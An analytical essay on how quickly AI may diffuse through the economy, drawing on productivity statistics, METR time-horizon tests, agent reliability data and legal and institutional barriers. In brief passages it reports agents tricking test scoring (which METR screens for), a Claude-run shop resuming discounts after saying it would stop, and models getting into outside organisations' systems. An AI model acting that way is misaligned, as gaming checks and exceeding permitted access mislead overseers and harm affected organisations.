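### Why productivity statistics may lag

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give another reason why a new technology can seem to have no effect for years. Firms have to train staff, redesign procedures and adapt software before they benefit from a general-purpose technology. This work creates something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as investment.

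Suppose an insurer has 100 workers who each settle one claim a day. For a year, ten of them stop settling claims and redesign the process instead. Output falls to 90 claims a day, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are building something useful. The next year, all 100 work on claims and settle 120 a day. Measured productivity rises by 33%, but part of that gain is the return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore dips below its true path and later grows faster than it, which gives the curve its J shape.

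Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied their method to computer hardware and software in the United States and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures.

A small amount of hidden investment could conceal AI's current benefits. The time American workers say AI saves them averages about 53 minutes a week per worker. If the average worker spent another 53 minutes a week on AI training, meetings about AI and failed pilot projects, the gain would disappear from the statistics. Spending that much time seems believable, at least in large companies.

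Flat productivity statistics in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against AI, though they aren't evidence for it either. The J-curve can be used to excuse any technology that disappoints, but it does imply that measured growth will eventually overshoot. If firms spend ten years reorganising around AI and productivity in 2036 is still on its old trend, hidden investment will no longer be a good explanation.

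### Have the delays become shorter?

Electrification might be an unusually slow case. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The 2008 draft reported an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

This figure is the time between a technology's invention and when a country starts to adopt it, which Comin and Hobijn infer from the shape of the later growth in use. It covers poor countries as well as rich ones, so it overstates how long the United States usually waits. For steamships and motor ships, they estimate an American lag of 25 years, while half of the countries took about a century. The figure leaves out everything that happens after adoption begins, including the slow rebuilding that delayed the gains from electricity.

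The lags have shortened a great deal. In the draft, technologies invented ten years later reached countries with a lag 4.3 years shorter on average, and the trend was about the same before and after 1950. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag before countries adopted it |
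|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

This is a good reason to doubt that AI will take 45 years to arrive anywhere, and it has already arrived nearly everywhere. But some of the shortening comes from how the lags are measured. The figures for 4G count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The data end in 2023, so a technology invented in 2009 could not show a lag of more than 14 years. The starting dates are also debatable. Electric cars are dated from a General Motors prototype, although they were on the roads around 1900. Dating AI from the 1950s would make it one of the slowest technologies in the table.

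Solar power and electric cars spread slowly even though they are recent, so the speed of adoption depends on the kind of technology as well as its date. The technologies that spread quickly mostly did so through equipment that people already had or could buy cheaply. Chatbots and office agents belong in this group, but robots probably don't.

Even when a technology arrives early, it may not be used heavily. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted only 53% as intensively as rich countries do. Mobile networks are an exception.

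### The dispute over ChatGPT's first 100 million users

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months perhaps the most misleading statistic in the debate over how fast AI spreads. A widely shared chart shows that ChatGPT reached that number far faster than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify did, and many people take this as proof that AI is spreading at an unprecedented speed.

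Some of their objections concern the chart's comparison of ChatGPT with other services. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, while ChatGPT was useful on the first day. Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix began with few titles and charged for a subscription. The chart also omits Pokémon Go and Meta's social network Threads, which grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, though Threads then turned out to be "something of a dud".

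Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that two months is too short to show how quickly organisations will change the way they work. Reorganising an accounts department around ChatGPT takes much longer than the evening a curious person might spend trying it. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, so growth slowed sharply once curious people had tried it.

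They are right about the chart, but the slowdown was weaker evidence than they suggested. Doubling in a year is still fast, more than a billion people now use AI of some kind, and ChatGPT has clearly not followed the same course as Threads.

A fairer comparison is with personal computers. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs took three years to reach 20%. *Lab vs. Life*, a review of the essay, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that PCs were expensive while ChatGPT was free, and that people used AI for so few hours that its adoption may have been slower than the PC's. Their reply was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now, because AI's share of all working hours has risen to 6.3% from at most 3.5%. Most of that increase came from new users rather than longer use per person.

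*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes the less exciting phase that usually follows the first rush as a social process in which people pass on information and learn. Early adopters show others what is possible, the others try it, and people keep what proves useful and forget the rest. According to the newsletter, AI adoption so far has been completely normal, even boring, and when bosses force a tool on their staff, the managers are really the ones adopting it. An order from above can therefore very quickly raise the number of users without making the tool more useful to them.

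### AI needs no new wiring

Electricity needed power stations, cables and eventually new buildings, but an AI company can release a new model to every office worker with a web browser the day it is ready. David and Wright describe two main obstacles to electrification, costly power and old factories, and neither has an obvious equivalent for a chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. In the 1990s, people waiting for computers and internet access to get cheaper often learned to use them at work or at a friend's house. Removing the wait doesn't save all of that time, because people now have to learn after the product arrives.

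One of their own examples suggests that "slightly" is too low. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day, apparently because people were learning slowly. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which picked the type of model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything. An agent that works from a one-sentence request could remove other learning curves in the same way.

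Organisations are harder to change than menus. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as the guide notes, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. An insurer's forms, approvals and job descriptions fix the order of work, as shafts and belts did in factories, and are designed for a person at every step. But the insurer can change them without demolition, and AI can help write the new ones.

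*Lab vs. Life* suggests two ways around the problem. AI might be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs without anyone redesigning them first. Or new firms might out-compete those that adapt slowly, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. Electrification offers some support for the second idea, since much of its benefit came through new factories. The equivalent for AI would be an insurer organised around AI agents from the start.

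It is also unclear which stage of electrification AI resembles. If ChatGPT was the equivalent of the first factory motor, the same 36-year wait would put the boom in the late 2050s. But businesses have spent decades putting their records and communications on computers. If the computer was the equivalent of the dynamo, as David thought, AI may be closer to the unit drive, and a boom could come within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that earlier waves of technology have already captured much of the available gain, so AI tends to speed up steps that weren't bottlenecks. Because the analogy doesn't show which view is right, it gives much weaker support for "decades" than its frequent use suggests.

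### What different speeds would mean for 2036

Economists often use a logistic curve, a standard version of the S-curve, to describe how a technology spreads. Zvi Griliches used it in 1957 for the spread of hybrid corn among American farms. The formula is:

share of the ceiling reached = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the year, m is the year use reaches half its eventual ceiling, and k is the speed. Use takes 4.39/k years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

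On a logistic curve, the odds (the share of the ceiling reached divided by the share remaining) grow by the same factor every year. They are 1 to 9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold increase. Suppose AI is at 10% of its ceiling in 2026. If going from 10% to 90% takes ten years, AI reaches 90% in 2036. If it takes 30 years, the odds grow only 4.3-fold by 2036, and AI reaches about 32%.

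Factory electrification also took roughly 30 years. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. A logistic curve with a 30-year rise passes close to all three figures.

Nobody has measured the ceiling for AI, and it is as uncertain as the speed. For a stress test, Chen assumes that AI will be able to do 60% of tasks and that firms will automate 80% of those, which gives a ceiling of 48%. The table starts from AI's 6.3% share of American working hours in 2026 and shows the share in 2036 for different ceilings and speeds.

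| Eventual ceiling | 10 years from 10% to 90% | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of working hours | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| 63% | 57% | 31% | 20% |
| 100% | 84% | 38% | 23% |

Whether AI could eventually be part of 63% of working hours or all of them matters a lot for 2036 if it spreads at the fastest speed, but hardly matters if it spreads at the slowest.

AI use has recently grown faster than electrification did. Reported time savings from AI rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of working hours in about a year and a half. If AI use levels off at 63% of working hours and grows in step with time savings, it would take about 19 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling, and AI would be used in a third of working hours in 2036. The growth in hours of use since August 2024 implies that the same rise would take 12 years or less, and that AI would be used in at least half of working hours in 2036.

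These projections extrapolate ten years from less than two years of data. They also apply the logistic curve to how intensively people use AI, though it is better suited to counting adopters. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't spread logistically when diffusion is measured by intensity of use. Better models could raise the level at which use plateaus partway through the decade, as unit drive did for electricity, and work done by unattended agents may not show up in anyone's working hours.

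The most doubtful assumption is that AI use can keep growing as it has. Hours per user have been flat since late 2024, so nearly all the recent growth has come from new users. About two in five American workers already use AI in a given week. If the rest used it as much, workers would use AI in only 16% of their working hours. For that share to rise much further by 2036, people will have to use AI for far more of their work than today's users do.

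## Whether success on tests means dependable work

People will hand over much more of their work to AI only if they can rely on what it produces. The third premise of the slow-diffusion argument is that they can't yet. The test results of November 2026 look like strong evidence against that premise, but their strength depends on how METR, the nonprofit behind the best-known tests, calculates its numbers.

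### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times, software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which an agent tricked the scoring instead of doing the work. For each agent, METR fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

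In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed harder tasks because its old ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, so the pace has roughly doubled.

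A working month is about 170 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings from it. If the November pace holds, in about 10 months (September 2027) agents will have even odds of completing a month-long task, and in about 22 months (September 2028) they will have even odds of completing a year-long one. At the older pace, those milestones would take about 18 and 43 months. The trend shouldn't be extended much further, because by late 2036 the November pace would lead to tasks of nearly 150 million working years, close to what the entire American workforce does in a year.

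Even the two-year version assumes that the trend will continue and that the human times are right. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the dates above by only about four months.

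The most important assumption for the economy is that progress carries over to other work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, though it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. If agents improved equally fast in a field where horizons are a hundred times shorter, they would be only two years behind, but they may not improve that fast. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

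### What a 50% success rate is worth

An employee who failed half of her assignments would soon lose her job. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph built on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, and that horizons are much shorter at 80% success. For Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April, the horizon was about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%. If the horizon at 50% were 27 hours and the curve had the same shape, the horizon would be about 7 hours at 80%, 3 hours at 90% and 16 minutes at 99%.

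The 99% figure is calculated from a fitted curve rather than measured directly. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. But METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they do, the length of task that agents can complete with 99% success would grow from 16 minutes to a full working day in about a year and a half, at least for software tasks with checkable answers. Marcus is therefore right about how reliable agents are today, but his objection gives little reason to expect the gap to last until 2036.

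A 50% success rate can also combine tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could hand them over safely. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed group.

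An agent that succeeds only half the time can still save time, even when nobody can predict which attempts will succeed. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, an agent gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes an hour. The person always spends the hour checking and has to redo the whole job half the time, which averages five hours instead of eight. If checking takes four hours, delegation saves nothing. In general, delegation is worthwhile when checking takes less time than the success rate multiplied by the length of the job. This assumes that the agent costs little to run, its failures are useless, and the check catches every mistake.

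The time needed to check an agent's work matters about as much as its success rate. Verifying an audit may mean repeating most of it, but OpenAI's researchers evidently think that checking is worth their time. In October they ran agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff.

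### How errors accumulate and how agents repair them

Sceptics often use a simple calculation to argue that even a low error rate per step makes AI agents unreliable on long unsupervised jobs. If an agent does each step correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 20-step job 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step job 37% of the time.

The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the agent's mistakes. People constantly make mistakes in long projects and still finish them, because they notice that a total looks wrong and go back. Agents also correct mistakes. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and tries something else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper from March 2025, attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Success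 on a long task therefore depends on how often errors remain uncorrected.

| Uncorrected errors per step | Success over 20 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 37% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten has an uncorrected error rate of 0.1%, which puts it in the second row. It can do jobs ten times as long as an agent that catches none of its mistakes, with the same chance of success. The arithmetic that makes long jobs look impossible also explains how horizons can grow so fast. Halving the rate of uncorrected errors doubles the horizon, so a model that looks only slightly better at each step can manage far longer jobs.

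An AI agent can fix a mistake only if it can tell that something went wrong and can still undo it. Software work often allows both. But an agent that emails a confidential price list to the wrong customer gets no error message, and it can't take the email back if it notices later. METR's tasks are unusually forgiving of mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: software can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and very few tasks heavily penalize a single mistake. A good deal of office work is also forgiving, though. A draft contract, for example, can be wrong several times without harm before anyone signs it. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the tests provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers.

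### Agents in real work

A success rate leaves out much of what an employer needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), coauthored by Kapoor and Narayanan, among others, proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center notes. The paper divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes such as a reworded request, whether anyone can predict when it will fail, and how much harm its failures do. Tests of 14 models on two benchmarks showed that reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much more.

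Suppose two agents each handle 80% of customers' requests correctly. The first fails at random, while the second fails at every refund and nothing else. A firm can send refunds to a person and leave the rest to the second agent, but someone has to check everything the first agent does. The February results suggest that agents were closer to the first kind than one would guess from their accuracy. The models in that study are now at least ten months old, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

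The newest evidence comes from inside OpenAI. It reports that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35% on research tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of attempts to launch training runs and 29% of jobs building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as models improved.

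Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that test scores badly mislead. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied.

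OpenAI's results suggest faster progress on longer tasks. If curves like METR's describe OpenAI's four success rates, the length of task that agents complete at any given rate between about 25% and 50% grew roughly fourfold in seven months, which is close to METR's pace. So agents seem to be improving at about that pace on long tasks they often fail, but only slowly becoming dependable on short ones.

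The two findings are compatible if many failures have little to do with task length. On METR's tests, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the length of task agents can handle to about a quarter. At OpenAI, it cuts that length to about a tenth, from two or three hours to 16 minutes. Errors that accumulate over many steps can't explain why agents fail at a fifth of quarter-hour tasks, and Naam's figure already accounts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The failed tasks probably require something the agents lack, such as an unusual skill or knowledge of how things work at OpenAI. This is the best evidence for the third premise, because people can't stop supervising an agent that fails unpredictably at small jobs, even if it does well on large ones.

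METR's own tests on messier work also show weaker results, with agents performing substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software scores it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR test, in which six models, all since overtaken, tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training about 33 times faster, and each further 1% took them roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500. Each model could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The agents were good value on small budgets, but beyond about $3,300 people were cheaper than even the best agent.

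### Knowing the office and learning on the job

A test task comes with all the information needed to do it, while an office task often depends on background knowledge, such as the details of a recent dispute with a supplier. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project can be much faster, up to ten times faster by an estimate that Naam cites, so a 27-hour test task might take them less than three hours. This would explain much of the apparent gap between METR's results and OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents succeed at almost half of the tasks estimated to take two to four hours, and those estimates presumably come from people who know the company's systems.

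Even a model that makes no mistakes can lack knowledge about the company using it, and being unable to acquire that knowledge is a worse problem. A new bookkeeper can ask once why the firm always pays a certain supplier late and remember the answer. A language model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training, so the model won't have the answer next time unless the product saves it as a note and includes it in the model's input. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this lack of continual learning was the main reason companies couldn't use models as they use employees, who become valuable largely by building up context and learning from their own failures.

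Saved notes and access to records already supply many of the facts agents need, such as which minivan Gemini's user owned. It is less clear whether agents can turn experience into better habits. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office. The model gave staff too many discounts. When an employee questioned the policy, it announced that it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. In a second phase later that year, newer models, better records and compulsory checks largely ended the shop's losses, with much of the improvement coming from the records and checks.

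How long this problem lasts depends on why the knowledge is missing. If the gap is a constant handicap that makes every task ten times as hard, better models would make up for it in 3.3 doublings, or about a year. But even a very capable agent can't know what two partners agreed over lunch if no one recorded it. Firms can write more of this down, which would give agents an advantage, because a thousand copies can use the same notes while each new employee has to learn the job again. The customer-support system that taught newcomers the best workers' habits from past conversations shows that records can hold more know-how than anyone deliberately put into them.

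A good test would compare a fresh copy of an agent with one that has spent six months in one office, using the same model for both. OpenAI's figures don't allow this comparison because the models changed between March and October.

### Work that nobody can specify in advance

Even an agent that knew the office perfectly would need to know what people wanted it to do. In an interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, Narayanan discusses an economy in which AI has automated every task that people can specify precisely. On this view, people would still do the work that nobody can specify in advance, including deciding which problems are worth solving.

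In April 2026, METR reported that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program, although the best time horizons were then around half a working week or less. Rebuilding an existing program is among the easiest long jobs to specify, because the original shows what the output should be.

But people also buy things they can't specify. A café owner who wants a logo may not be able to describe it well enough to rule out bad ones. An agent can draw forty, see which ones she likes, and draw more like those until she has one she loves by lunchtime. She spends only minutes choosing, and a designer might have charged her for a week's work. Chatbots learned much of their manner in a similar way, from people who compared pairs of answers and picked the better one without defining a good answer.

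The owner still made the decision, as Narayanan could point out, but it took her one morning and nobody paid a designer. So the claim is wrong as a general rule about which jobs will survive. It holds up better for work whose quality nobody can judge quickly. Someone who chooses a research direction may wait years to learn whether the choice was good, so developers have very little to train a model on.

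Agents are improving even at work of this kind, though from a low starting point. Newsroom America reports that within a year, the best models' designs for new AI tests went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in METR's terms, although METR's staff still judged none of them useful. At OpenAI, people supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. But some staff who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another believed he was still better than the agent at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

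*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that once AI can make a decision, that decision stops giving a firm any advantage over its competitors, and human decision-making moves up to harder questions. Better AI can't refute this argument, which may well be true. But it leaves open how many people a firm needs to make the harder decisions, and a company with one person making excellent decisions would be consistent with it.

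### Software engineering as a test case

Narayanan and Kapoor chose software because AI is most capable there, adoption has been very fast and few regulations stand in the way. They describe the work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a team has verified and will answer for. AI has compressed the middle layer. They think the outer layers are harder to compress because they require a deep understanding of the code, the business and its customers, and because people want somebody to be accountable.

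Writing code is only part of a software developer's job. Earlier studies put it at between 9% and 61% of developers' time. A study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found that with AI agents they wrote eight times as many lines but published only 30% more releases. Meta had a similar gap between growth in code changes and growth in new features.

These two numbers fit the weak-link arithmetic. If one part of a job makes up about 26% of the work, doing it eight times as fast raises total output by 30%. Doing it instantly would raise output by only 36%, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that better coding alone would change little from here. The calculation is rough, since agents may write wordier code and releases vary in size.

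Supervision uses up some of the time that agents save. In logs from volunteer developers, only 44% of the code that agents wrote made it into the version the developers saved. Code that people accepted without review introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by humans. The volunteers may not be typical, but these figures help explain why careful teams still read what agents write.

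The employment data are less reassuring than the essay's title. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that the number of coders in the United States is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so part of the slowdown may come from coders starting their own businesses. If growth stayed that much slower for ten years, though, there would be about a quarter fewer coders than there would have been without AI, even if their number never fell.

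Layoffs can overstate or understate AI's effect. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Narayanan and Kapoor found similar causes behind every supposed AI layoff of software engineers that they examined. They add that firms mostly adjust by hiring fewer people, because firing experienced staff loses the knowledge that makes AI useful.

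There isn't yet enough evidence to reject, as they do, the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability. Agents at OpenAI still fail at more than half of the half-day tasks that researchers give them, so the absence of mass layoffs so far is little evidence of what firms would do with dependable agents.

Much depends on whether AI speeds up only the middle of the sandwich, writing code, or also the outer layers, deciding and verifying. The developer Simon Willison largely agrees with the essay, but in a post of the same title, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Willison (2026) reports that AI also helps him decide and verify. He still supplies the deep understanding of the problem and the solution. If AI just halved the time that the outer layers take, output per engineer would be about 2.5 times what it was before agents, instead of 1.3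 times.

Engineers could still keep their jobs if people wanted 2.5 times as much software. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand is far from its limit, and they point out that American programming jobs grew from almost none in 1950 to millions while software kept getting cheaper to make. However, the GitHub study found that AI led to more mobile app releases but didn't increase how much people used the apps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more room for growth in business software, where programs can replace processes that people now do by hand.

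They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison is apt, but a crane also lets one operator do the work of many labourers. In the interview, Mounk raises the related possibility that although existing companies need a person to blame when something breaks, companies built around AI from the start might organise responsibility quite differently. A handful of people at such a firm could answer for everything its agents release, if customers and the law accepted this.

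## How institutions, physical limits and public opposition slow the spread of AI

The fourth premise of the slow-diffusion argument is that many limits on AI depend more on people and institutions than on the technology, so better AI won't remove them. For example, whether customers and the law would accept a firm in which a handful of people answer for everything its AI agents do depends more on judges, insurers and voters than on the agents. The premise is true of only some limits. In 2026 a California agency took 198 days to approve an expansion of Waymo's driverless taxi service, and better driving would hardly have sped up the approval. But the state banned the same cars from its freeways in November because they kept driving into roadworks, a fault that better AI could fix.

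### Old records, permissions and the order of work

Large companies use AI nearly everywhere, yet it has changed few of their jobs. In an article Mint ran in 2026, Gary Rivlin explains that before an AI system can do more than summarise meetings, it needs the right data, permission to use them, limits on what it may do, and people with a defined role in overseeing it. Companies usually have to set all of this up from scratch because each has different software and procedures.

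Old computer systems make data hard for AI to reach. If a customer's address is in one database, her payments are in another and her complaint is in a scanned letter, an AI agent can't deal with the complaint until somebody connects the three. Replacing such systems can take decades. The US Internal Revenue Service keeps individual taxpayers' records in a system that dates from the 1960s, and it has been trying to replace it for more than twenty years. It can't switch the old system off to try out a new one, because tax payments keep arriving. Better AI should help a lot with replacing old systems, because agents can already rebuild some existing programs.

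Better AI helps less with deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. If an insurer lets an agent pay claims as well as read them, the agent might lose it millions instead of just embarrassing it. Someone has to decide how much the agent may pay and who is to blame if it pays the wrong person. A more capable agent is more worth giving these permissions to, but it can also do more damage with them. According to Financial Express, several leading AI companies disclosed during 2026 that their own models had got into outside organisations' systems, which gives a cautious security department a good reason to refuse.

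The biggest gains often require a company to change the order of the work. Suppose a claim for a dented bumper takes 40 minutes of work but waits ten days for three people to approve it. Even if AI cuts the work to one minute, the customer still waits ten days. In Rivlin's alternative, AI assesses the damage from the customer's photographs, approves the claim and triggers payment almost at once. This would end the wait but also the approvers' jobs, and the company may need their help to make the change.

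Paying insurance claims instantly on the basis of photographs also makes fraud easier, because AI can generate the photographs. American adults correctly identify images from recent AI models only 54% of the time, close to chance, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Better AI therefore partly tightens this limit, because it gives the insurer a new reason to keep a person in the process.

James Landay of Stanford, whom Rivlin quotes, expects organisations to need five to ten years to make the big changes. If he is right, most of the reorganisation will have happened by 2036. That is slow by AI companies' standards but much faster than the "decades" that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

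New companies could avoid these problems by starting without old databases or layers of approval. The American insurer Lemonade tried this in 2016. It opened with a chatbot that handled claims and soon announced that it had paid a claim in three seconds. By 2025 its customers were paying roughly $1 billion a year in premiums, about a tenth of 1% of the American market for property and casualty insurance. Lemonade's early AI was much weaker than today's, so a new insurer might grow faster. But it would still have to get licences state by state, hold enough capital to pay claims and persuade people to leave a company they already know, and AI helps little with these tasks.

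### Three obstacles to cheaper legal help

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that even very good AI won't by default get legal clients what they want for less money, although law looks easy for AI to change because lawyers work mostly with text. The obstacles they describe are rules about who may practise law, opponents who use the same tools, and the need for people to judge cases and understand contracts.

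American states make it illegal, in some places a felony, for anyone but a licensed lawyer to apply the law to a particular person's situation. These rules do harm in debt collection. Creditors filed about 4 million debt lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993, and more than 70% of defendants lose because they don't respond. New York provides a form with boxes to tick, but one of the options is "laches", the defense that the other side waited too long to sue. The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court to protect the volunteers from these rules. The judge agreed, but an appeals court threw out the protection because he had applied the wrong constitutional test.

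A company whose AI tool explained the same form would run a similar risk. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits of this kind in at least four states since 2011 and agreed to change its business model to settle one.

Better AI may make the law matter less, even if the law stays the same. A defendant can ask an ordinary chatbot what laches means, and no bar association can supervise every such conversation. The rules therefore probably limit products built for legal problems more than they limit people's use of ordinary chatbots for legal help. If so, they make the chatbot forecast more likely to hold in law, where people would get good advice but still have to fill in and file the form themselves.

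Benefiting from AI is harder when opponents use the same tools. Suppose two companies in a dispute each spend $100,000 on lawyers, and AI makes every document ten times cheaper to produce. If each side responds by producing ten times as many documents, both still spend $100,000 and neither is more likely to win. The same would happen if documents became a hundred times cheaper and each side produced a hundred times as many.

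Something similar may have happened when documents became digital. In American lawsuits, each side has to search its records for whatever the other side requests. Digital records were easier to search, but there were far more of them, and lawyers could run up their opponents' costs by asking for too much or handing over too much. In a survey of Fortune 200 companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, or by about 40% after inflation. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence is too thin to show what digital documents caused, and the companies may have faced more lawsuits or bigger ones. The argument also doesn't apply to work without an opponent, such as writing a will, and it hardly applies to the debtor, who now loses because she files nothing.

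Cheap lawsuits would also give judges more to read. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, whom Curl and colleagues cite, expects two to five times as much litigation. He calculates that moving the country's whole budget for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. Courts could let AI do more of the work, and an early report from Brazil suggests that it is already helping courts there resolve cases faster. Curl and colleagues oppose replacing judges, but they present this as a value judgment rather than an empirical finding. The limit on court capacity will last as long as people insist on human judges, though in small debt cases some may prefer a same-day ruling from AI to waiting two years for a judge.

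Some states have loosened the rules on legal practice. Arizona let people who aren't lawyers own law firms, and the number of businesses it authorised under the new rules grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah ran a similar experiment and received only 20 complaints. Lawyers and business groups petitioned the supreme courts of both states to restrict the experiments. Arizona's court refused, but Utah's raised the entry requirements, and the number of authorised businesses there fell from 39 to 11. So a reform can be scaled back even when it works well, and better AI might make this more common by giving lawyers more reason to fear new competitors.

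AI could also lower prices without doing any legal work. In a 2017 survey, lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on work they could bill for. They spent much of the rest finding clients, doing administrative work and collecting payments. If AI took over all their non-billable work and there were enough clients, the same lawyers could do about three and a half times as much legal work, and rules about who may give legal advice wouldn't prevent this.

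### Approval and liability in medicine

An AI system that makes diagnoses needs a regulator's approval, and someone has to be liable when it misses a disease. The longest record of this in practice comes from IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized it as the first AI system to give a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial with 900 patients, it caught about 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of those without it. Its maker accepted liability for the diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance, so family doctors could use it without being liable for readings they weren't trained to check.

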